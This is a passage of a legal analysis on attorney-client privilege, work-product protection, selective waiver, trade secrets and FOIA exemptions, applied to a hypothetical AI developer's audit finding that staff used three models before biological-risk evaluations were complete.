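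An investigation that starts with a legal threat has a much better claim to privilege. The energy company FirstEnergy and its board hired two law firms within a week of an indictment in an Ohio bribery case that implicated the company. Prosecutors had also sent it subpoenas. A trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to disclose the lawyers' investigations because it had later used the results for business decisions. The Sixth Circuit reversed that order in October 2025. Diamant and colleagues report that the court based privilege on whether a company seeks legal advice, not on what it does with the advice later. FirstEnergy faced possible prosecution when it hired its lawyers, whereas the example audit started because it was due.

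The federal tests don't govern every lawsuit. California's state courts apply California's own privilege law, and federal courts generally apply state privilege law to state-law claims. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court considered the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client, not the purpose of each document. This test helps a company whose lawyers were acting as lawyers, but probably not one whose auditors work for the board.

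### Work-product protection

A company that can't establish attorney-client privilege often claims work-product protection instead. This covers documents that a party or its representative, lawyer or not, prepares in anticipation of litigation. It is meant to stop one side in a lawsuit from taking advantage of the other side's preparation. In the Ninth Circuit and most other circuits, courts ask whether the company created the document because of expected litigation, and whether it would have created something substantially similar anyway.

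The protection is also easier to overcome. An opponent can obtain the document by showing that it has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyers' own thinking. In Upjohn, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an opponent would have to make a far stronger showing to obtain notes of what witnesses had told the lawyers, because such notes reveal how the lawyers assessed the answers.

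Nobody had threatened to sue the example company when its auditors began work. Once they report, a lawsuit by the attorney general or by shareholders is easy to foresee, and a memo from the company's lawyers on how to defend against it would probably qualify for protection. The audit report itself would not become protected retroactively.

### Technical reports that lost their protection

Courts have applied these rules most often to data breach reports. In these reports, as in safety audits, technical specialists examine why a control failed.

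Capital One had contracted with the security company Mandiant since 2015 to respond to breaches. After confirming a breach in July 2019, the bank hired a law firm, and all three signed a letter placing Mandiant under the lawyers' direction. The plaintiffs still obtained Mandiant's report in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020). The court accepted that litigation was likely when Mandiant began its investigation, but the letter described the same services as the existing contract. The bank also paid for the work first from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, and then from its cybersecurity budget. It only later relabeled the payments from that budget as legal costs.

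Mandiant sent the report to Capital One's lawyers first. The report then went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant, and the court took this as further evidence that the bank needed it for business reasons. Capital One lost because it could not show that Mandiant would have written a different report if no lawsuit had been expected.

Clark Hill, a law firm that suffered a cyberattack in 2017, claimed that there had been two investigations, one by Duff & Phelps, consultants hired by its outside lawyers, and one for business purposes by its usual security vendor, eSentire. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found little sign that eSentire had conducted a separate investigation. There was no evidence that eSentire had produced any findings, and Clark Hill had stated that its understanding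 of the attack came solely from its lawyers and their consultants. The Duff & Phelps report included pages of security recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with some of its leaders and IT staff and with the FBI.

The judge rejected both work-product protection and attorney-client privilege, concluding that Clark Hill had really wanted the consultants' expertise in cybersecurity. His court is bound by the D.C. Circuit, which has the most generous test for privilege, so a company cannot count on even that test to protect a technical report.

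Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, received two security alerts on May 29, 2019. It hired a law firm that day, and the law firm hired Kroll to investigate the next day. In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania noted that the purpose stated in Kroll's contract was to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. The court reasoned that a company that does not yet know whether a breach has happened cannot believe that a lawsuit will follow. The executive who signed the contract testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits and that Kroll would have done the work regardless. Kroll gave the report to Rutter's, and there was no evidence that the lawyers had received it first.

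Only a handful of companies had won work-product protection for a breach investigation by 2021, according to McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim*. The retailer Target, one of them, ran an ordinary investigation, whose results it disclosed, and a separate one to inform its lawyers. The credit agency Experian won in a California federal court in 2017, partly because it kept the full report from its own incident response team. The health insurer Premera lost in Oregon, where the Ninth Circuit's rules also apply, because the only apparent change after it found its breach was that outside lawyers took over supervising the security firm Mandiant from Premera.

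### What the cases imply for a routine safety audit

A routine safety audit would be harder to protect than any of these reports. The breached companies called in lawyers within days of discovering a suspected attack, when lawsuits were at least plausible. An audit unit follows an annual plan, uses an existing budget, and probably produces much the same report each year. It sends the report, with recommended changes, to the board and to the managers who have to fix the controls. Courts relied on similar facts when they ruled against the breached companies. Law360's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019) had already warned that plaintiffs might obtain security assessments and audits from before a breach.

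The company could try to copy Experian by keeping the audit report from the team responsible for the control. In the example, this would mean that the people who decide when staff may start using a model would not learn how three models had reached staff too early.

Putting the general counsel in charge would also undermine the audit unit's independence, because the general counsel usually answers to the chief executive. A board committee could avoid this by hiring its own outside lawyers. But hiring them every year to direct a routine audit would be expensive, and a judge might well conclude that their main job was to keep the report secret.

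### In-house lawyers in Europe and England

The choice of lawyer matters more in the European Union. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege in the European Commission's competition investigations does not cover communications with in-house lawyers, because employees are not independent enough of their company. Diamant and colleagues add that EU law often does not protect communications with non-EU lawyers either. *Akzo* concerned competition law, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, so a developer should expect the office to take the same view when it requests documents under the AI Act. If the company's general counsel in California wrote a memo about the example finding, a US court might treat it as privileged while the Commission could demand to read it.

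English law protects in-house lawyers' advice under "legal advice privilege", but it defines the client narrowly. According to WilmerHale's *Protecting Legal Professional Privilege in the Age of AI*, only employees whom the company has authorized to seek and receive legal advice count as the client. A lawyer's interview with an ordinary engineer would usually fall outside this privilege. A separate "litigation privilege" can cover such interviews and outside specialists' work, but only if their dominant purpose is to conduct litigation that has begun or that the company reasonably expects.

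The Court of Appeal read litigation privilege broadly in *SFO v ENRC* (2018). ENRC, a mining company, had investigated allegations of corruption, and the Serious Fraud Office demanded its lawyers' interview notes and its forensic accountants' papers. The court protected both because ENRC reasonably expected a prosecution and had carried out the work mainly to resist or avoid one. The ruling would not help a company that ran a scheduled audit without expecting a prosecution.

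### The argument for privilege

Lawyers who advise AI companies to use privilege are trying to solve a real problem. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, discusses red teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its faults. Done properly, this work produces extensive records, which a plaintiff could use to prove that the company knew about a flaw. Fear of this gives companies a reason to write less down, and privilege weakens that reason. The U.S. Supreme Court argued similarly in *Upjohn* that without the privilege, companies would still consult lawyers but would investigate less thoroughly.

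When Eichen and colleagues wrote, President Biden's AI executive order was still in force and no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming. They thought privilege would probably apply if lawyers directed the tests to advise on compliance with the law, but they did not guarantee it. They recommended that outside lawyers hire the testers, that the company use a different vendor for its ordinary tests, and that only employees who deal with the legal risks see the results. They considered it safest to tell regulators and the public nothing about the results, or as little as possible. A developer that followed this advice for its safety audits would be deciding, before the auditors had found anything, not to report to outside bodies.

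Privilege also encourages candor less than it seems to. It belongs to the company, which can waive it without asking the employees who spoke, so it gives little protection to an engineer who fears blame. The stronger argument for privilege is that it may make the company more willing to keep records. The signatories of the White House accord have committed to a team that checks their controls, but the accord's published text does not stop that team from writing vague reports.

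### What privilege did to cybersecurity investigations

Cybersecurity shows what can happen when lawyers take charge of technical investigations. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed people across the industry, including companies' security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers (Baker, 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*). They concluded that lawyers frequently harm the long-term security of their clients and of society by trying to keep the response to a breach confidential.

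The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* covers a study that describes lawyers shaping ongoing risk assessments as well as incident reports, so that an opponent has no paper trail to use. Safety audits are closer to those ongoing assessments than to incident reports.

Interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how often it happens or how many later breaches it causes. Some interviewees may also have had grievances, since investigators and insurers want information that lawyers withhold. But law firms' published advice supports the researchers' account. After the Clark Hill decision, an article on LexBlog advised companies to leave recommendations for fixing the problem out of the lawyers' version of a breach report, and to make sure that it "focuses on assisting counsel, not improving data security". An audit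 unit that wrote its only report this way would leave out its recommendations, the part most likely to prevent another lapse.

When the Ninth Circuit refused to widen attorney-client privilege, it warned that a broader test would encourage companies to add lawyers to every business decision in the hope of avoiding scrutiny.

### Keeping the audit and the legal advice apart

A company can avoid most of this with a two-track method, in which the auditors write a factual report and the lawyers advise on it separately. In Target's more elaborate version, the lawyers had a second team investigate the same breach. After a routine audit, the lawyers can usually work from the auditors' report and interview staff only where a legal question depends on what someone knew. Upjohn followed roughly this order. The accountants found the payments, the lawyers then investigated, and the company told the SEC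 about the payments but withheld what employees had told the lawyers.

For the example finding, the method would work like this:

1. The audit unit tests the control under its annual plan and records the dates and scores. No lawyer directs the work.
2. As soon as the auditors suspect that the law may require a report, the head of audit asks the company's lawyers for advice. That request can be privileged, but the dates in it are not.
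3. The audit report goes to the board committee and to the managers who must fix the control.
4. The lawyers write a separate memo on whether the company must report the lapses, how many violations a court might count, and what the company can safely say in public. Only the directors and employees who need the advice receive it.

Suppose the auditors traced the lapses to an access system that never checked whether an evaluation had finished. Their report could read:

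> Staff began using 3 of 12 models before the biological-risk evaluation was complete, contrary to the published framework. One of the 3 later scored above the risk threshold. The access system does not check whether an evaluation has finished. We recommend that it block internal use until the evaluation is complete.

This gives the board and an outside body what they need to understand the failure. It also gives plaintiffs a dated record that the company knew about the failure, a risk that the two-track method does not remove. The record will do less damage if the company fixes the access system promptly, because it will then also show that the audit worked.

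The method can fail if the auditors give legal opinions. If they wrote that the company had committed three violations of SB 53, the attorney general could quote them, even though it is unclear whether the lapses count as one violation or three. The auditors should say that the company broke its framework, since checking that is their job, and let the lawyers interpret the statute.

A more serious failure happens when facts move into the lawyers' memo. Managers who know that outsiders may read the audit report have a reason to ask for changes. The biological score might go to the lawyers "for advice", followed by the cause of the lapses, until the audit report contains only a sentence like this:

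> For certain models, the timing of internal use and evaluation was not fully aligned.

A safety institute, or a director who read only the audit report, would learn almost nothing from that sentence. The company might not get the secrecy it wanted either, because if the lawyers' memo became the only full account of what went wrong, a court could treat it as the business record the company needed anyway, as the judge did with Clark Hill's report. The lawyers therefore have their own reason to want a complete audit report. They can read a draft and point out errors, but the head of audit should have the final say on the facts and keep a record of every change that lawyers or managers request.

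The company can also undo the separation by circulating the documents carelessly. An assistant might attach the lawyers' memo to the audit report in the board papers, and someone might then forward the whole file to the engineers fixing the access system. Many of them would not need the legal advice, and the company could lose the privilege by sending it to them. If the two documents stay separate, the board can send the audit report to a safety institute and withhold the memo.

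## Giving privileged findings to an authority without losing the privilege

A safety institute that has read the audit report might reasonably ask why the company thinks it had no duty to report the three early starts. The quickest answer would be to hand over the lawyers' memo, but the memo, unlike the report, is privileged, and the company could lose that privilege by sharing it. If lawyers directed the whole audit, sharing the audit report carries the same risk.

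### How disclosure ends each protection

Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, so a client who voluntarily shows privileged advice to an outsider generally waives the privilege. The client then normally cannot use it to withhold the advice from anyone else. This applies even if the outsider is sympathetic. In *Permian Corp. v. United States* (1981), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that a client who wants secrecy can refuse to disclose the advice even to a "friendly" agency. Courts make exceptions for disclosure to people whose help the lawyer needs, such as translators, and to parties who pursue a joint legal strategy with the client. A safety institute or private evaluator would rarely fit either exception.

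Work-product protection is harder to lose, because showing a document to a neutral person doesn't help an opponent in a lawsuit. According to Diamant and colleagues, a company waives the protection by disclosing the material to an adversary or by making a potential adversary more likely to get it.

The Ninth Circuit applied much the same test in *United States v. Sanmina Corp.* (2020). Sanmina, an electronics manufacturer, had given its in-house lawyers' memos to a law firm that was valuing a subsidiary for tax purposes. Sanmina lost attorney-client privilege over the memos because it wanted a valuation, not legal advice, but it kept work-product protection because the firm was not an adversary and was unlikely to pass the memos to one. It then lost that protection for the factual parts of the memos by relying on the firm's valuation in a dispute with the tax authorities.

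### Whether a safety institute is an adversary

An agency investigating a company is an adversary for purposes of work-product waiver, even if the company is cooperating, but an outside accountant usually isn't. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010) that a company could show work product to its accountants without waiver because they were neither potential adversaries nor a conduit to one.

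Like the accountants, the US institute, CAISI, works by agreement and cannot fine anyone. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which has already used export controls against Anthropic. A court could see the department as a potential adversary and the institute as a conduit to it.

Whether work-product protection survives would depend largely on what the institute had agreed to do with the memo. If it may use the memo only for technical evaluation and must get the company's consent before sharing it, the company has a good argument that the protection survives. The argument is weak if the institute may share the memo whenever its duties call for it. These terms don't help with attorney-client privilege, because for that privilege the institute is an outsider whether or not it is an adversary.

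### The attempt to waive selectively

Companies have long asked courts for a rule of selective waiver, which would let them show privileged material to a government agency and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit accepted such a rule in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given its lawyers' memo and report to the SEC under a subpoena, and a private plaintiff then sought them. In a single paragraph, the court held that the waiver was limited to the SEC, because a broader one might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate them.

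Other appeals courts did not follow. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) reports that nine had rejected selective waiver before the Ninth Circuit did the same that year.

The Tenth Circuit gave one of the fullest explanations for rejecting selective waiver, which would let a company share privileged documents with the government and still withhold them from others, in *In re Qwest Communications International* (2006). Qwest, a telephone company, gave 220,000 pages of privileged documents to the SEC and the Justice Department, which were investigating it, and held back another 390,000. Shareholders who were already suing Qwest asked for the 220,000 pages, and the court let stand an order requiring Qwest to produce them. It doubted that companies needed selective waiver as an incentive to cooperate, since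 Qwest had cooperated while knowing about the lawsuits and the unfavorable case law. It also worried that employees would speak less freely to company lawyers if the company could pass their words to the government with little risk to itself.

For the example company, the most important federal decision is *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation*, written by Judge O'Scannlain for the Ninth Circuit in 2012. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, was working with the heirs of Superman's creators in a dispute with D.C. Comics over rights to the character. A lawyer who had worked for him took documents from his files and sent them to D.C. Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them unredacted copies of the documents. D.C. Comics then demanded everything the prosecutors had received, and won. The court rejected selective waiver because it encourages disclosure to the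 government rather than frank talk with lawyers, which is the purpose of the privilege. The court said that if a new privilege for cooperation was needed, Congress should create it. Congress has done so for banks that share material with their supervisors, but not for AI developers.

The court also made no exception for Toberoff as the victim of the suspected crime. He wanted the same outcome as the prosecutors, but he had no common legal interest with them because they had not agreed on a joint strategy. An AI developer that merely shares a safety institute's wish for safe models would lack a common legal interest with the institute for the same reason.

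California's state courts reach a similar result under their own statutes. *McKesson HBOC, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Kay, 2004) also began with an audit finding. In 1999, auditors found improperly recorded revenue at a subsidiary of McKesson, a healthcare company. McKesson's lawyers interviewed 37 current and former employees and wrote a report, which McKesson gave to the SEC and federal prosecutors under confidentiality agreements. Investment funds suing McKesson obtained the report and the interview memos. The appeals court said it had no power to add exceptions to a privilege the legislature had created.

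McKesson lost its work-product protection too, because that protection depended on whether the recipient had its own interest in keeping the material confidential. The court found that the agencies had no such interest apart from the agreements, since their aim was to get the documents. A safety institute might do slightly better, since it has its own reasons to keep details about biological weapons secret. But those reasons don't extend to a lawyer's estimate of how many violations a court might count.

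### Which side has the better argument

Judge Boggs made the best case for selective waiver in his dissent from the Sixth Circuit's *In re Columbia/HCA Healthcare* (2002). He argued that if a company cannot show a privileged document to the government alone, it will usually not show it to the government at all. Private plaintiffs lose nothing under selective waiver, because without it the company would have kept the document from them too.

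The D.C. Circuit gave the best argument in *Permian* against letting a company share privileged findings with an authority and still withhold them from others. A client who claims that a document must stay secret should have to keep it secret, and should not be able to "pick and choose among his opponents". Once a company has used privileged advice to win favor with one opponent, there seems to be little reason to make the next one litigate without it.

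Courts have also relied on evidence that companies cooperate anyway, but that evidence is weaker for safety institutes. Qwest and McKesson were under investigation, and cooperating could earn them lenient treatment. A developer that volunteers a finding to an institute without enforcement powers gets no leniency in return, so fear of waiver may well decide whether it shares the finding. Boggs's argument is therefore stronger for an institute than for the agencies he had in mind. It still doesn't rebut the objection that selective waiver has little to do with frank legal advice, so the argument is better made to a legislature than to a court.

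### What Rule 502 does

Congress enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502 in 2008 to limit the damage from waivers. The United States Code's *Article V. Privileges* (2023) contains the rule and its drafters' notes. Three parts matter here:

- Rule 502(a) limits how far a waiver spreads. If the company gives a privileged document to a federal office or agency, it loses protection for related documents only if the waiver was intentional, they concern the same subject, and fairness requires a court to consider them together.
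- Rule 502(b) covers mistakes. If an assistant accidentally attached the lawyers' memo to the audit report before sending it to CAISI, the memo would stay privileged, provided the company had taken reasonable precautions and acted promptly to get it back.
- Rule 502(d) lets a federal court order that a disclosure connected with a lawsuit before it waives nothing, and the order binds everyone in every other federal or state case.

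The first two apply to any federal office, even one with no enforcement powers, but not to a state agency, a foreign institute or a private evaluator.

The company couldn't get an order under 502(d) for a voluntary report, because there would be no lawsuit. Diamant and colleagues say that responding to a subpoena probably isn't enough either, and that courts typically want a dispute to resolve, such as a motion to quash the subpoena, or an ongoing grand jury investigation. The company also couldn't wait until shareholders sued and then ask the judge to approve a disclosure to CAISI, because a statement of congressional intent in the Congressional Record (2008) rules out using 502(d) to let parties agree on selective waiver for an investigating agency.

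An earlier draft of the rule, published for comment, went further and provided that disclosure to a federal agency would not waive privilege against private parties. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 12-13, 2007* (2007), government agencies strongly supported the clause, while bar groups and private lawyers adamantly opposed it. The lawyers feared that agencies would press companies even harder to give up their privileges.

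The committee voted unanimously to drop the clause. Members said they couldn't determine whether companies would cooperate without it, and they regarded much of the dispute as political. To be reliable, the clause would also have had to bind state courts, but most states reject selective waiver. The committee sent Congress the arguments and draft language without taking a position. Emery predicted in *The Death of Selective Waiver* that Rule 502 would end the three-decade campaign for a national rule.

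Even if the clause had survived, it might not have helped a company that reported to CAISI, because it covered only agencies exercising "regulatory, investigative, or enforcement authority". An AI law that copied it would protect disclosures to the agencies companies fear most, but not to CAISI, which they might be willing to talk to.

### Four workarounds

Qwest's confidentiality agreements allowed the agencies to share its documents whenever this furthered their duties. Some of the documents became evidence in a criminal trial, and the Justice Department kept no record of where the others had gone. The court in *Qwest* left open whether a stricter agreement could have preserved the privilege. In the Ninth Circuit, a stricter agreement can't preserve attorney-client privilege, because *Pacific Pictures* rejected that theory outright. A strict agreement is still worth having because it makes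 a leak less likely and supports the argument that work-product protection survives.

Lawyers have tried to avoid waiver by describing their interview notes to an agency orally instead of handing them over. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), the law firm Morgan Lewis had done this for the cable maker General Cable, and two former employees charged by the SEC asked for the notes. A federal magistrate judge in Florida was "not convinced" that reading out a memo differs meaningfully from producing it, according to Paul, Weiss' *Recent Decision Finds Waiver Based on Oral Downloads to the SEC*. He ordered the firm to produce the notes it had described. Lollar and Eddy (2018) point out in *Florida Waiver Ruling Reinforces Substance Over Form* that the notes it had not described to the SEC stayed protected. So did the material the firm had shared with General Cable's accountants, Deloitte. The parties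 later settled the document dispute, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It binds no California court, but a company would be unwise to assume that a California judge would be more lenient.

**Reports that contain only facts** are the best of the four options, provided the company takes the facts from access logs, evaluation records and the audit unit's own report. A lawyer who summarizes interview notes instead reveals the notes, even if every sentence in the summary is factual. Investigators often tell companies that they can safely describe what witnesses said because facts are never privileged, but NYU's *Oral Downloads of Interview Memoranda to Government Regulators Waive Work Product Protection* calls *Herrera* the clearest rejection of that argument.

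**Disclosure under compulsion.** A company that objects to a demand, loses in court and then complies has not disclosed voluntarily. But receiving a subpoena is not enough to make a disclosure involuntary. Toberoff had asked prosecutors for one, and the Ninth Circuit treated his disclosure as voluntary because he never tried to withhold or redact anything. California's statute is somewhat more protective, since only a disclosure made "without coercion" waives the privilege. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2008), a state appeals court accepted that energy companies had acted under coercion when they gave privileged papers to federal investigators who could have punished them for refusing. A company that gives findings to a safety institute with no power to compel or punish has no basis for claiming coercion.

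### Limited waiver in England

English courts allow much of the selective disclosure that US courts refuse. They ask whether a document is still confidential against the person who wants it, so a company can share privileged advice with one recipient for a stated purpose and withhold it from others. In *British Coal Corporation v Dennis Rye* (1988), British Coal had given privileged documents to the police for a criminal case. The Court of Appeal let it keep the privilege in its own civil claim, reasoning that a party should not suffer for helping a prosecution.

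The High Court extended this to regulators in *Property Alliance Group v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2015). The bank had shared privileged material with financial regulators under agreements that let them pass it on or publish it in some circumstances. Similar exceptions had counted against Qwest, but the bank kept its privilege against a customer that was suing it. It would have lost the privilege in anything the regulators made public.

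The example company could therefore give the memo to the UK AI Security Institute on written terms and probably still withhold it in an English lawsuit. English courts apply English privilege law wherever the communication took place. The written terms would not help much in California, where a federal court would probably apply US law to advice from American lawyers to an American company and find a waiver.

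### The privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have claimed a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would protect their internal reviews even if no lawyer was involved. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case in which a federal judge in Washington refused to let the plaintiff see minutes of staff meetings where doctors had reviewed a patient's care. The judge thought doctors would stop criticizing one another's work honestly if plaintiffs could read what they said.

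Most courts have not accepted this privilege, though it would have suited safety audits very well. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a Ninth Circuit case with facts close to those of the example, an injured crew member wanted the minutes of safety meetings held before his accident. The court ordered the cruise line to produce them, reasoning that companies review safety to prevent accidents and lawsuits, and rarely stop because someone might read the results. In 2000 it added that it had never recognized the privilege in any form. A California appeals court rejected the privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) because only the legislature can create one.

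The reasoning in *Dowling* seems right about whether companies will hold safety reviews, but less so about how candidly they will write them up. Some legislatures have addressed the concern about candor by statute. *Qwest* lists several states that protect environmental audits or insurers' compliance reviews, and a few, including Texas and Kansas, that let a company give an environmental audit to an agency without waiving the privilege. SB 53 contains no similar protection for AI safety audits.

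### The memo, the institute and the shareholder

Suppose the company gives CAISI the lawyers' full memo. The institute promises in a letter to keep it confidential unless the law or the institute's duties require disclosure. Six months later, a shareholder sues in a California federal court, claiming that the company misled investors about its biological evaluations, and asks for everything the company gave the government about them.

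Under *Pacific Pictures*, the company has lost the attorney-client privilege, and the letter doesn't change that. The company can still claim work-product protection, but only for the parts of the memo that its lawyers wrote because they expected a lawsuit. That probably includes the pages on how to defend against the attorney general, but probably not the pages on whether SB 53 required a report, because the company would have needed that advice even without a lawsuit. The shareholder will therefore get the SB 53 pages.

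For the remaining pages, the judge must decide whether CAISI was an adversary or a likely conduit to one. The exception for the institute's duties makes it harder for the company to win on this point. If it loses, it can still ask to black out its lawyers' opinions. The trial judge in Qwest's case allowed this, and the Fourth Circuit has held that opinions can stay protected even when the facts lose protection.

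The shareholder will also ask for the lawyers' interview notes. Because CAISI is a federal office, Rule 502(a) should normally protect notes that the company never shared. But fairness can require the company to disclose those too, as in *United States v. Coburn*. A company accused of bribery in India had given prosecutors detailed accounts of 42 interviews, and two former executives facing charges obtained related material that it had not handed over. The example company would run a similar risk if it quoted the helpful parts of its investigation in its own defense. The California Court of Appeal (2026) describes an earlier order in the case before it that made a company called Intuitive produce an investigator's reports, subject to a private review by the judge, after the company had put the investigation at issue.

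A different recipient would change some of these answers, assuming the same lawsuit in federal court:

| Who receives the memo | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection | Does Rule 502(a) limit the waiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Lost | Uncertain; depends largely on limits on sharing | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Lost, though probably not in an English court | Uncertain, for the same reason | No |
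| METR | Lost | Probably survives under a strict contract | No |
| California attorney general | Lost if the company volunteers it | Lost if the company volunteers it | No |

In a California state court, *McKesson* would make the claim of work-product protection harder still.

The company would have taken these risks for very little benefit. The shareholder could learn from the memo which public statements worried the lawyers, but CAISI would learn almost nothing from it about the model or the failed control. The audit report would be far more useful to CAISI, and the shareholder could demand that report whether or not the company had sent it to anyone.

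If CAISI asks why the company filed no separate report with California, the company can state its position without revealing its lawyers' advice:

> The attached audit report describes the three early starts. The company maintains that SB 53 did not require it to report them separately.

The developer should not add that its lawyers had considered the question and thought the state might disagree. That sentence would disclose part of the memo, and the shareholder could use the disclosure to ask for the rest.

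## Protecting trade secrets and security-sensitive details in a report

Even without the lawyers' memo, the company may not want to send CAISI the unedited audit report. Parts of it might help a competitor, and other parts might help someone build a weapon or break into the company's systems. Trade-secret law usually leaves a company free to share its own secrets, but export controls and classification rules can forbid sharing even if the company is willing.

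### What counts as a trade secret

Under California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An AI developer's audit report could contain several trade secrets, such as the questions in a biological evaluation, the techniques testers used to bring out a model's full ability, or the release date of an unannounced product. Knowledge of what doesn't work can also qualify, because a record that an expensive safeguard failed could save a competitor months of work.

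The broken promise in the example finding is different, because a competitor gains nothing by learning that staff used three models too early. The company could still lose customers if this came out, but only through embarrassment. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) cites the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy's argument that information lacks the required economic value if its release would only damage a company's reputation. That seems right for the three early starts. The dates might reveal how quickly the company moves from training to release, but the report can instead give the number of days early that each model went into use.

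### Sharing a secret without losing it

Unlike attorney-client privilege, trade secret protection is not lost when a company shares the information in confidence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that owners lose their rights by publishing a secret or disclosing it to people who have no obligation to protect it. The company should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality before it sends anything.

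Secrets can still leak when people change jobs. An evaluator who has read the company's test methods might later join a competitor, and California law voids most agreements that would prevent this. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court also refused to restrict a former employee's new job merely because he would inevitably draw on his old employer's secrets. The company can sue over actual or threatened misuse, but it is hard to prove that someone used what they remember, so limiting who reads the secrets protects them better than a lawsuit.

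Plaintiffs may also obtain the report in litigation. A federal judge can order the company to produce trade secrets while limiting who may read them, and California's trade-secret privilege does not apply where it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. This risk exists whether or not the finding is reported, but public-records requests become possible only once a government body has the report.

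### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, including documents that companies have sent it. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". The D.C. Circuit defines trade secrets narrowly under this exemption, as secret and commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices used to make goods for trade. A method of testing a finished model might fall outside that definition, so most of an audit report would have to qualify as confidential commercial information to be withheld.

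For decades, courts protected such information mainly when its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain similar information. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) made an exception for voluntary reports. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear power companies set up an institute to collect candid accounts of safety problems at their plants. The institute gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not pass them on without consent. When a campaign group asked for copies, the D.C. Circuit let the commission keep them secret, holding that Exemption 4 protects commercial information a company volunteers if the company doesn't customarily publish it.

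The U.S. Supreme Court abolished the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each of more than 321,000 stores received through the food-stamp program. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning and held that information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

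The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies to consider both conditions. An assurance of confidentiality can be explicit, or implied by how the agency has treated similar records. If an agency warns in advance that it will publish what it receives, the information loses its confidential character. A developer that emails an audit report to CAISI without asking for an assurance would have to rely on an implied one, which is hard to show for a new kind of report.

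### Confidential but not commercial

A promise of secrecy doesn't protect information that isn't commercial. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), a watchdog group asked about the companies supplying a drug for federal executions. The government argued that naming them would bring bad publicity and cost them business. The D.C. Circuit rejected this, as Varadarajan explains, because the information itself has to concern trade or profit. Otherwise a company and an agency could hide almost anything embarrassing by agreeing to keep it secret.

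The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit adopted a similar test in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), holding that information is commercial only if someone made it to be sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Journalists had requested reports on the job categories, race and sex of federal contractors' workers. The department released the reports of contractors that didn't object and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 that did. One of them, the security company Allied Universal, argued that its number of guards revealed how many hours of guarding it could sell. The court found that connection too indirect and ordered disclosure.

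By that test, the three early starts are probably not commercial information, because they concern what staff did with models inside the company. The biological score is more likely to qualify, because the court's examples of commercial information include records of the health and safety experience of products, and the company may later sell the high-scoring model.

Courts have disagreed about reports that resemble safety audits. After Volkswagen pleaded guilty over its scheme to evade emissions rules, an independent monitor checked its compliance program, and the *New York Times* asked for the monitor's report. According to the Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. DOJ* (2021), a New York judge refused to treat everything about a compliance program as commercial. Of the material the government had described, she thought only Volkswagen's internal sales goals clearly qualified as commercial.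 Midpage's *100Reporters LLC v. United States* summarizes an earlier case about a monitor at the engineering company Siemens, in which the court accepted the government's use of Exemption 4. The government had argued that the monitor's papers revealed details of Siemens' operations, partners and orders. An audit report that describes only the failed control looks more like the Volkswagen report than the Siemens papers.

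Under a 2016 amendment, an agency can withhold even commercial information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that Exemption 4 protects the company's commercial or financial interests. A federal judge in California had earlier reasoned that any release causes the required harm because it ends confidentiality. The Second Circuit's view is more convincing because the California reading would give the amendment no effect.

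Most of the Volkswagen report stayed secret anyway under Exemption 5, which covers an agency's internal deliberations. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld those redactions in *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Dep't of Just* (2024) without deciding what "commercial" means. Exemption 5 would rarely help keep an AI developer's report secret, because an internal auditor works for the company. Volkswagen's monitor, by contrast, was chosen by the Justice Department, which used his advice to enforce a plea agreement.

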